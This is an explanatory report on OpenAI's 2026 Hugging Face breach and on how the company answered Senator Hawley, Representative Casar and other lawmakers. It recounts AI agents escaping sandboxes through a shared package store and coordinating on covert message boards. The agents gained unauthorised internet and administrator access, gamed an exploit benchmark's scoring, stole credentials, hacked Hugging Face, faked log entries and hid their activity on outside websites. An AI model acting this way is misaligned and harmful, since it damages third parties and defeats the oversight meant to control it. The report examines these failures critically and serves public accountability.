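# OpenAI's response to Senator Hawley's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and what came of it

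## The Hugging Face breach and what OpenAI had disclosed by early September 2026

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share open-source AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. No person had directed them to attack anyone. OpenAI admitted its part on July 21 and published a technical account on August 26.

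Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation on September 9. He chairs the Senate subcommittee that covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he asked 16 questions, requested documents and set a deadline of October 1. Other senators from both parties were also pressing the company, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

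Hawley used a letter request, which is a written demand from a member or committee of Congress that carries no legal penalty if the recipient ignores it. A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testify that courts can enforce. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* mentions this difference and also reports that OpenAI had already published a good part of the answers by the time Hawley wrote, which matters just as much for judging the company's response.

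### Warnings in May and June

The problem began during training, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI runs many of its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit how a model's actions can affect the outside world. Agents in these sandboxes could still install software through Artifactory, a package store developed by JFrog and hosted by OpenAI. OpenAI wanted to keep most of these agents off the internet and isolated from each other, but Artifactory was connected to the internet and shared by many agents, which gave them a way around both restrictions.

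On May 12, an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 26 (the August report), OpenAI treats that note as the first entry on the agents' message board. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet, partly with tips from the board. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board, and also saw internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

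The August report doesn't say whom that team told, and neither does the shorter post that accompanied it, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the post, the company writes that nobody yet understood the wider implications.

A second warning came a month later, and it reached people whose job was to respond. On June 26 agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym and linked it to agents using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI describes this episode in the August report but omits it from the shorter post, although it is the plainest case of staff seeing the problem and letting a test continue.

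By OpenAI's account, the late-May warning came during the period of the training runs, and the advice to let an evaluation continue dates from June 27. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, combined the two events, summarising the August report as saying that OpenAI saw models escape in late May and let the evaluation run.

Late on July 4, the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, found signs of an administrator-level compromise, and rebuilt the service, which also happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know the board existed or understand what it meant. It also says evaluations resumed on July 7. The Next Web gives July 8, but the earliest agent runs in METR's outside review of the breach, *Brief independent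 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), start at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, so OpenAI's date looks right. Hawley later called the leadership's decisions "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Each task hides a piece of data called a flag, which the agent is supposed to retrieve through one specified vulnerability. OpenAI ran the evaluation with some safeguards switched off to see the models' full abilities. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

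By July 8, agents had regained internet access and built a new message board. On July 10, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them for the others. On July 11, agents got Hugging Face's servers to return internal data and then to run commands. They had administrator-level access across several of the company's computing clusters within 13 hours of controlling a single server process. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13.

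According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 production server processes and completely controlled at least one machine. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, took production credentials and copied a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

For the number of agents involved, the figures come from METR, an AI safety research group that reviewed the incident with a second group, Redwood Research:

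- OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these experiments.
- About 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13.
- They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.
- About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of the agents never used the board, but of 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use, and the other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells to the public.

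OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI first said, in July, that the models were trying to get the test solutions. METR concluded from the agents' recorded reasoning that their main aim was to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents hardly needed the solutions by then. They had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary by the Redwood researcher on the review. But they had read the academic paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scoring program would reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have just handed in the flags.

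OpenAI accepts much of this in its shorter August post, but still describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver. If METR is right about the motive, keeping answer keys off the internet would not have been enough to prevent the breach.

### How the facts came out

Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had run from start to finish, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

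On July 19 an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity around Artifactory credentials. The agents were still active and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters that day. Staff began shutting down the ExploitGym runs. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. This exchange was how OpenAI found out that its own agents were the attacker. Simon Willison, a software developer who built a timeline from a later OpenAI talk, picked it as his favourite detail.

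OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement in the breach on July 21. In the post, it named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and explained that the models had been trying to get a high score on a test. The post contained nothing about May or June.

OpenAI immediately came under pressure to disclose more. Its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the incident on July 23, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and a day later a spokesperson promised a technical report without giving a date. On July 28 OpenAI updated its first post, now describing the "pre-release model" as an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the breach, and had entered "a few" more accounts in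 other evaluations. A further update on July 29 said that the security firm CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI and that METR and Redwood were reviewing the models' behaviour.

In August, OpenAI disclosed the events of May, first in its talk at the Black Hat security conference and then in the August report. Its July 28 update had said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. That statement still stands, but OpenAI added in the August report that on July 19 agents running on another internal model had regained administrator rights over Artifactory, and that this model came from the same family as Astra, the company's next release. OpenAI stressed that it had trained the two differently.

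Even then, the list of affected services may have been incomplete. According to The Next Web, researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more sites that the company had not disclosed.

### What the August report contains

The August report is 38 pages long. It covers the test environment, the events of May and June, the breach, the agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems, the company's response, and the causes OpenAI sees in its training methods. It ends with a table of events timed to the minute.

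OpenAI is fairly blunt about the causes. It found that training had rewarded the main model for cheating, probing the systems around it and improvising contact with other agents. Probing and the more serious kinds of contact became more common as training went on. OpenAI had also trained the model to be unusually persistent, then given it tasks it could not solve.

OpenAI withheld details from the published text by omitting them or using a placeholder, rather than by blacking out passages. It refers to one outside platform, where the agents stored stolen material, only as "Organization 1". It describes the internal model without naming it and doesn't say how many agents were involved. It identifies staff by function, as "on-call response staff" or "leaders responsible for incident detection and response", so a reader cannot tell who let the June run continue or who approved the restart on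 July 7. The marked redactions OpenAI made in the August 26 documents are in METR's report.

The fixes come in four groups:

- **Security.** OpenAI is cutting research systems' routes to the internet and running risky code inside virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It also plans regular automated attacks on its own defences.
- **Monitoring.** Automated monitors now have to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, in all training by reinforcement and all evaluations where a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.
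- **Alignment.** New training is meant to teach models to stop or ask when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.
- **Incident response.** A new protocol is to settle when staff must escalate a concern, who can halt a run and who can approve its return.

The last group bears most directly on what went wrong in June and July, and it was the least finished. Under the heading "Changes made", OpenAI writes that it "is developing" the triggers for escalation and "will identify" the teams that must take part. Other steps had already interrupted the company's work. It stopped all use of the internal model on July 25 and paused reinforcement learning on the models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26.

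OpenAI says its models' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. It also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims deserve some caution because they rest on tests OpenAI ran itself after the breach, when it knew what to look for, and METR's agreement with the company excluded any check of them.

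OpenAI wrote in its August report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter post published the same day that they "should have". It said in both that it was still reviewing how staff had handled those signals.

### The limits of the METR and Redwood review

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood carried out the review. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

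OpenAI set the period under review, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the reviewers on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The review excluded everything else, including the May events, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, how the behaviour arose in training, the quality of the safeguards, and OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. The findings therefore do not address what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June or why testing continued. The reviewers did not see the August report before it came out.

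Within those limits the reviewers had good access, and it improved because they kept asking. They began with about 80 transcripts of agent runs, then received a larger set of about 285, which contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. When they reported the gap, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning intact, plus 1.2 million raw entries from the message board. METR estimates that this covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board from July 7 to July 13. For June 26 to July 6, the reviewers saw only one transcript and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical step.

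The reviewers could not run the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had blocked access to it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The reviewers also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. Because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that it made errors and described the agents' actions too charitably, and could not rule out that it had lied.

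Several matters inside the agreed scope stayed open:

- A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 UTC on July 12, among them the main coordinators of the attack. The reviewers suspect that some outside process killed the runs, but do not know.
- About 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents had faked as experiments. The reviewers found only small, obvious cases and could not exclude subtler ones.
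- They could not rule out that other models accounted for a small part of the activity.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. Citing intellectual property, it cut various quantities and some context on how the internal model was trained and used, and it limited verbatim quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty, down from over a hundred in the private version. METR states that, except where marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The reviewers also acknowledge that, while drafting, they were aware a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgment calls, though they stand by the findings.

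In late July, METR had itself described a more ambitious, full investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it would trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's fixes would work, and it could take weeks or months. One reader, commenting on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted access like that of the federal board that investigates plane crashes, required by law if necessary. The reviewers, however, called the arrangement an excellent precedent. OpenAI let them in while its own inquiry was still running and twice gave them more than it had first offered, but it also chose the dates and had final say over what they could publish.

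## How OpenAI had answered earlier requests from Congress

On August 10, before Hawley sent his questions, Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, and 28 colleagues sent OpenAI 23 questions about the breach. They also asked the company to publish its logs of what the agents had done. OpenAI replied on August 31, a week after the deadline. It sent no logs, and for much of the rest it pointed the lawmakers to material that was already public. Casar called the reply insufficient.

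That exchange is the closest precedent for the Hawley letter. OpenAI also had private contacts with Congress over the summer, and Hawley had demanded documents from the company on another subject a year earlier.

### Private meetings and a request for a briefing

On July 29, eight days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, Altman was in Washington to talk to senators about upcoming models. He met Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, a Republican (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*). He was also due to see Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Altman told reporters that he had discussed the hack with senators "a little bit" and that it wasn't the focus of that day's meetings. OpenAI had not yet told the public about the events of May and June, and there is no public account of whether Altman told the senators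 about them.

Two days later, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez asked OpenAI for a formal briefing. Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, chairs the House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, is its ranking member (the senior member from the minority party). Their letter, which the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published, is short and fairly mild. They were concerned that the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company had apparently failed to notice in time. They also raised the concern that guardrails that stop people from misusing AI models can stop security teams from using the same models to investigate an attack.

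Ogles and Ramirez wanted the briefing "as soon as possible", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's August 3 announcement, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). They set no date, asked no numbered questions and requested no documents.

No report has surfaced that the briefing took place, but that is weak evidence that it didn't. OpenAI had given House committee staff a classified briefing in April, before the breach, and the details in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) came from a committee aide. OpenAI said at the time that it had held several such briefings with House and Senate committees in a single week, so another in August could easily have gone unreported. Ramirez signed Casar's letter ten days after sending her own. She may still have been waiting for her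 briefing, or she may have had it and wanted answers in public.

### What Casar and his colleagues asked

Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-wing House members. The 29 signatories were all Democrats and could not call a hearing or issue a subpoena on their own because Republicans controlled the House. On the day of their letter, The Next Web reported that Congress's efforts had amounted to several letters, one request for a briefing and a stalled bill, but no hearing or subpoena. It argued that AI companies kept the initiative because every fact Congress was asking about "arrived in a blog post from the company that caused it".

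Most of what the lawmakers knew came from OpenAI, but they had other sources. Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, and Casar's group also drew on reporting by Reuters and a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. During its own tests, the institute had found agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol taking two unsanctioned actions against real outside accounts and services.

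Representative Casar's office (2026) released the questions in full. Hundreds of agents had taken part in the attack, but many of the questions are about "the agent", in the singular, such as when it started the test, when it reached the internet and when OpenAI stopped it.

Other questions went well beyond what OpenAI had disclosed in July. The lawmakers asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident, and what it had done in response. They also asked how often in the past year a model in internal use had exceeded its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. They requested the evaluation's exact task prompt and scoring incentives, and the models' reasoning or at least a detailed description of it. Reuters had reported that monitoring systems were disconnected in earlier tests, and the lawmakers asked OpenAI to describe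 each case.

Two questions concerned the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous abilities in its models and matching them with safeguards. In the more pointed one, the lawmakers asked how OpenAI would now comply with the framework, given what its agents had done in July. They said that in February 2026 OpenAI had released a model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework calls for, even though it rated the model as high risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI had justified this by saying the model could not act on its own over long periods, but had also acknowledged that it lacked robust tests for that ability.

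The last question was what OpenAI still did not know about the incident.

Casar's group wanted OpenAI to make the logs public, a bigger request than sharing them confidentially with congressional staff. Such logs could contain stolen credentials, working attack methods and details of an unreleased model, so OpenAI had ordinary reasons not to publish them. But by the time it replied, it had already shared many of these records with METR and Redwood under conditions it controlled.

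### The reply of August 31

OpenAI replied to the lawmakers five days after it published the August report. In the reply, which Reuters reviewed and described in *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), OpenAI said that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", that it would watch more closely which tools its AI systems used and what steps they took, and that it had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests.

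None of this was really new. OpenAI had already described the shutdown work in its own report, as The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) pointed out. The goal there was a monitoring system with graded responses, ending in fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Until then, people would still make the decision. The other two measures also match fixes in the August report. (The Next Web dates the reply September 2, but that is the day Casar responded to it. His own letter gives August 31.)

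For the facts of the breach, OpenAI referred the lawmakers to its Black Hat talk, its August 26 post, the METR and Redwood review, and technical reports from Hugging Face and JFrog. From the August report, the lawmakers could work out most of the timeline, including which company had detected the intrusion first. They could also read why OpenAI thought the models had behaved as they did, which training it had paused, and how one of the models involved was related to its next release. Repeating all this in a letter would have added little, so OpenAI's answer wasn't necessarily evasive.

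The trouble with this approach is that it works only for questions the company has already chosen to answer in public.

### What the reply left out

Casar (2026) wrote back on September 2, this time alone. His first complaint was about the logs. Six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators", he wrote, "is not public release". He also objected to the narrow period that the review covered. Then he listed nine groups of questions that OpenAI had not answered:

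- How many times its models had reached the internet without permission from training or evaluation. OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, without describing or counting them. The August report does describe them, so the real gap was the count.
- The reported cases of disconnected monitoring. Casar wrote that no OpenAI document had described, confirmed or denied them.
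- How OpenAI had rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, who did it and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the evaluation began.
- How often models in internal use had exceeded their limits over the past year, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed.
- Whether it had shared information about the breach with law enforcement or any government agency. OpenAI named none.
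- The task prompt and scoring incentives, which both the OpenAI and METR reports describe but do not reproduce.
- Whether OpenAI had found every unauthorised action by these models, and how it could be sure.
- What became of the stolen credentials and data. The August report answers this only in part.
- Whether OpenAI would guarantee that nothing like this happened again, and whether it would keep pursuing AI that can repeatedly improve itself before it had the guardrails to do so.

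OpenAI's silence on whether an incident could recur is easy to excuse, because no company can honestly guarantee that it won't. Leaving out the number of earlier escapes, the safety ratings and the contacts with government is more serious. These are matters of record, and OpenAI could have answered in a few lines or said that it was still checking.

Casar also wrote that OpenAI's systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5 and that evaluations were "allowed to continue" both times. That is right for June, but in July OpenAI stopped them to rebuild its package store, though it restarted them too soon.

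Casar's overall verdict on OpenAI's reply is less informative than his list, because he gave the same verdict to Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, after also leading a demand for information about security lapses there. He told both companies "Your response was insufficient" and criticised both for withholding logs, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). By his account, Anthropic failed to fully answer most of the questions it was sent. Withholding raw records looks more like the industry's normal response to such letters than a practice peculiar to OpenAI.

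Casar gave both companies until September 15 to answer properly. No second reply from OpenAI has been reported. Casar wrote again on October 29 with 19 other House Democrats, and they were still criticising OpenAI's August 31 reply.

By then the lawmakers had found a more serious omission. Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the lawmakers, drawing on The New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its August reply. Casar's group had asked in August whether anyone inside the company had warned it. If the lawmakers' account is right, OpenAI left out the answer to a direct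 question. Casar's September 2 list of nine gaps doesn't include this one, presumably because he could not have known about the warnings.

The October letter was mainly about three researchers OpenAI had fired, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the outside review, had disappearing messages switched on. The company said it had fired the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but they said they had never shared confidential information outside OpenAI. The lawmakers called them "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman to promise not to fire staff for sharing safety information. They also sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13.

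### Hawley's demand of September 2025

Hawley had written to Altman before. On September 18, 2025, as chairman of a different body, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, he sent document requests to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Snap and Character.AI about the risks that chatbots pose to children. Three parents had testified before the subcommittee that week about what chatbots had done to their children.

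Hawley asked the companies for internal research, risk assessments, and records of design features meant to keep users engaged, according to the CADE Project's *Senate expands AI chatbot probe*. He also asked for data on incidents of harmful content and on use by minors, including their activity by day and night and how often children changed their accounts to get around age limits. The companies had until October 17, 2025, to respond. Hawley wrote that they could arrange an agreement with the subcommittee's staff if they thought any material was confidential, in a letter reproduced in his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

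Whether or how OpenAI answered is unknown. A spokesperson did not immediately comment when the demand went out, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025), but companies often ignore reporters and still reply to the senator. If OpenAI gave the senator documents confidentially, that would have left little public trace.

The 2025 case is more useful as evidence about Hawley. He had started with Meta alone the month before, held a hearing, and then widened the investigation to four more companies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, turned down an invitation to testify, and Hawley's office publicised the refusal. OpenAI therefore had reason to think he might follow a letter with further action.

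### How far the Casar exchange is a guide

OpenAI replied to Casar nine days before Hawley sent his letter. Both men had written about the same breach, and neither letter carried a legal penalty. If OpenAI treated Hawley the same way, he could expect a late reply that relied on the August report and contained no raw records and little about earlier warnings.

Casar's failure to get the logs is only weak evidence about what Hawley would get. It is a single case, and Casar belonged to the House minority, while Hawley chaired a subcommittee in a Senate his own party controlled, so refusing Hawley could cause more trouble. Casar also wanted the logs published, and a company that won't do that may still give documents to Senate staff in confidence. The public knows about the August 31 reply largely because Casar's office released it and attacked it. Hawley might keep a reply private while his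 staff reviewed it.

Answering Hawley the same way, by referring him to the August report, would have satisfied him even less. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he opened his investigation in response to that report and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from it.

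## The September 9 letter: Hawley's charges, questions and document requests

Hawley told Altman he was opening the investigation "in light of new, disturbing evidence". Most of that evidence came from OpenAI's August report and was two weeks old, but it went beyond what the company had said in July.

Hawley wrote that evidence of agents going "rogue" was "alarming enough", in a passage quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). He found it worse that OpenAI had known about the behaviour "and let the evaluations continue anyway".

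(Reporters have placed the letter on a Tuesday and the start of the investigation on a Thursday. September 9 was a Wednesday.)

### The charge of recklessness

Hawley supported the charge with a timeline. He wrote that OpenAI knew by May that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards. On June 26, agents found a way to get administrator access to the company's package store, Artifactory, where they were leaving each other messages. Between July 4 and July 7, OpenAI's leadership rebuilt the compromised server and approved a restart "without understanding what the agents were doing".

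OpenAI's chronology broadly supports all three, but they don't carry equal weight.

The May item is the weakest. The agents were still in training, so OpenAI had not yet let an evaluation continue, and it says nobody understood the wider implications of what one internal team had seen. But Hawley left out the team's more worrying observation, that an agent had internet access OpenAI had not allowed. A team could dismiss a note about a missing file as a quirk, but internet access from a system built to prevent it is a broken control. Staff could have recognised that without understanding how agents cooperate.

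In this passage, Hawley described what the agents did in June but not what OpenAI did. The omission is odd because his best evidence comes from the next day, when on-call staff advised letting the run continue even though responders had found the message board.

Hawley described the events of July more accurately than Casar (2026), who had overlooked the pause in testing. According to OpenAI's shorter August post, its security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt Artifactory before the evaluations resumed. The company had fixed the weaknesses it knew about but had not worked out what the agents were using them for, and by July 8 the agents had regained internet access.

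Hawley went beyond the published record in one respect, by writing that OpenAI's "leadership" had approved the restart. OpenAI has never said who approved it. The Next Web listed the identity of the approver among the questions still worth asking, along with why the evaluations restarted and whom, if anyone, the team told in May.

OpenAI's defence is that its staff did not understand what the early signs meant. This helps against an accusation of recklessness, which in law usually means going ahead despite a serious risk that one is aware of. But it comes close to admitting negligence, which means missing a risk that one should have noticed. Hawley's wording has elements of each, since he accused OpenAI both of knowing and of failing to understand.

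"Reckless" best describes the advice of June 27. It is harder to prove that whoever approved the July restart was reckless, if OpenAI is right that the leaders responsible for detection and response had not heard of the message board. But the company had found signs that something had taken administrator control of a server shared by many agents, which was a good reason to wait regardless of who knew about the board.

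OpenAI conceded in the August report that, "with the benefit of hindsight", it could have responded earlier (Fortune, 2026). Hawley argues that the company didn't need hindsight because its staff had seen enough at the time.

### Redactions and the outside review

Hawley's complaint that OpenAI had "redacted" its report was slightly inaccurate, since the company had mostly left details out. The difference hardly matters for his purposes, because the missing details include who advised letting the June run continue, the information he would need to prove his charge.

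He also accused OpenAI of giving the outside reviewers only "limited visibility into the circumstances leading to the attack and its aftermath" (quoted by Kapko).

That is a fair description of the review's agreed scope, but less so of OpenAI's conduct within it, because the company gave the reviewers more records when they found gaps.

METR's assurance about redactions doesn't resolve Hawley's questions either, because it applies only to the review's conclusions, which are about how the agents behaved and reasoned. Hawley was asking about the people in charge of the agents, a subject the reviewers had agreed not to cover.

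### The researchers' warnings and the question of liability

The letter came during a public argument among AI researchers. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

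Hawley used these warnings in his letter, telling Altman that three Anthropic researchers had given a figure above 10% that week. Press coverage of the letter names only Coxon and Hubinger, and attributes the figure to Hubinger.

As reported, the warnings are about where AI is heading and add no evidence about the breach. Hawley used them to widen his investigation, writing that he would investigate the hack "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products". He also wanted details of other incidents in which models had gone rogue.

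The wider scope makes it easier to answer the letter without giving specifics. A company can respond to a question about existential risk with several pages on its commitment to safety, but it has much less room to do that when asked who approved a restart on July 7.

Hawley then asked what might happen if agents hacked critical infrastructure, banks or utilities, which led to his broadest question: "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" The possibility of such attacks probably best explains why a subcommittee on disaster management was investigating a software company.

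Altman could not settle the question of liability, which is a matter for courts and legislators, but he could have said whether OpenAI accepts that it should pay for damage its agents cause. Hawley gave his own view at a hearing three weeks later, saying "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

### The 16 questions and the documents

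CyberScoop published the full letter with Kapko's article. Reporters summarised the 16 questions without listing them, so their coverage gives the subjects of the questions but not the wording or the number on each subject.

According to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, which broke the news of the letter, the questions covered the incident and OpenAI's response. Kapko gives the most specific summary, reporting that Hawley wanted detailed internal communications, exhaustive technical information, and the reasoning behind OpenAI leaders' decisions and actions around the hack. Hawley also requested records of the company's policies, its procedures and its handling of rogue AI activity, according to a Reuters story that Deccan Chronicle published as *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*.

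The internal communications would reveal more than anything else Hawley requested. Messages from late May, June 27 and the first week of July could show who had heard about the message board, what they made of it, and whether anyone objected to restarting. A thorough search might also turn up the warnings about poor monitoring that two employees had given executives months before the breach. These are the records a company would least like to hand over. Hawley allowed 22 days, but such records are slow to collect because someone has to search for them and lawyers will want to read them first.

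The technical information could fill the gaps in the August report, such as the number of agents, the name of the outside platform where they stored stolen material, and how OpenAI had trained and used its internal model. OpenAI had already collected many of the agents' records for METR and Redwood, so it could hardly object that gathering the material would take too long, though it could still object that the material was sensitive.

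The policies are easier to produce than they sound, and they would help show who was at fault. If OpenAI had a rule in June for when to halt a run and staff ignored it, much of the blame falls on those staff and whoever supervised them. If it had no such rule, the blame falls on the people higher up who launched tens of thousands of agents without one. OpenAI was still working on such rules in late August, which suggests that it had only weak rules before then, or none.

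Questions about OpenAI's later fixes were likely to produce the least new information, since the company had already published long lists of them.

The Next Web was sceptical of letters from Congress, saying they often produce documents but no answers. It also argued that OpenAI had made it harder for itself to evade the questions by publishing such a detailed timeline, because it could no longer fill its reply by retelling what happened.

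### OpenAI's first statement

OpenAI did not respond when Axios asked for comment on the letter, and did not immediately respond to Reuters. It then gave a short statement to other outlets. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that OpenAI saw the breach as "an important moment for AI safety" and as a sign of the dangers the whole industry faces as its models become more capable. The spokesperson said the company had conducted "an extensive investigation" and published a detailed report on what happened, what it had learned and how it was strengthening its security and alignment practices.

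ABC News, which carried the Associated Press story, named the spokesperson as Nate Evans and presented the same words as OpenAI's response to both Hawley and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat. Van Hollen had instead asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess its models' safety and risks.

OpenAI responded to both senators with one statement that did not engage with the points either had raised. In the published excerpts, OpenAI did not dispute the word "reckless", explain the redactions or say whether it would meet the October 1 deadline. It pointed to the August report, which Hawley had just called incomplete. OpenAI had responded to Casar in much the same way nine days earlier. Still, OpenAI was commenting to journalists within a day or so of a long letter, and companies rarely argue with a senator's charges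 in that setting.

On the day Hawley wrote, OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national rules on AI safety. According to The Next Web, its proposals would have required written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. Such a rule might well have covered the events of May and June, which OpenAI did not make public until August.

### Blumenthal's letter and the other websites

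Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, also wrote to Altman on September 9. He asked seven questions and wanted answers by September 24, a week before Hawley's deadline. In 2025 he and Hawley had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that would make developers of advanced AI submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying a system. The department would also collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as a loss of control, according to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), from Blumenthal's office.

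Hawley's main charge was that OpenAI had seen the danger and carried on. Blumenthal (2026), relying mainly on a wiki as evidence, argued that the agents' activity was "more sprawling" than the company had admitted.

Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on DseWiki, an abandoned German website, posted over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site to share answers and ways around restrictions. Blumenthal added that, according to the researchers, the agents may have tried to impersonate the site's administrators and had used anonymity tools to hide their activity. Fortune (2026) compared the wiki to the message board in Artifactory. The wiki had less traffic, but it belonged to an unrelated third party.

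Reuters reported that investigators had found unauthorised messages on more than ten other websites that OpenAI had not disclosed. TechSpot, summarising that report, mentioned a high school chemistry wiki, Polish tech workers' personal sites, and university link shorteners. Investigators believed that the agents from the German wiki were also responsible for these messages. The activity was closer to spam than to hacking, although it involved bypassing restrictions.

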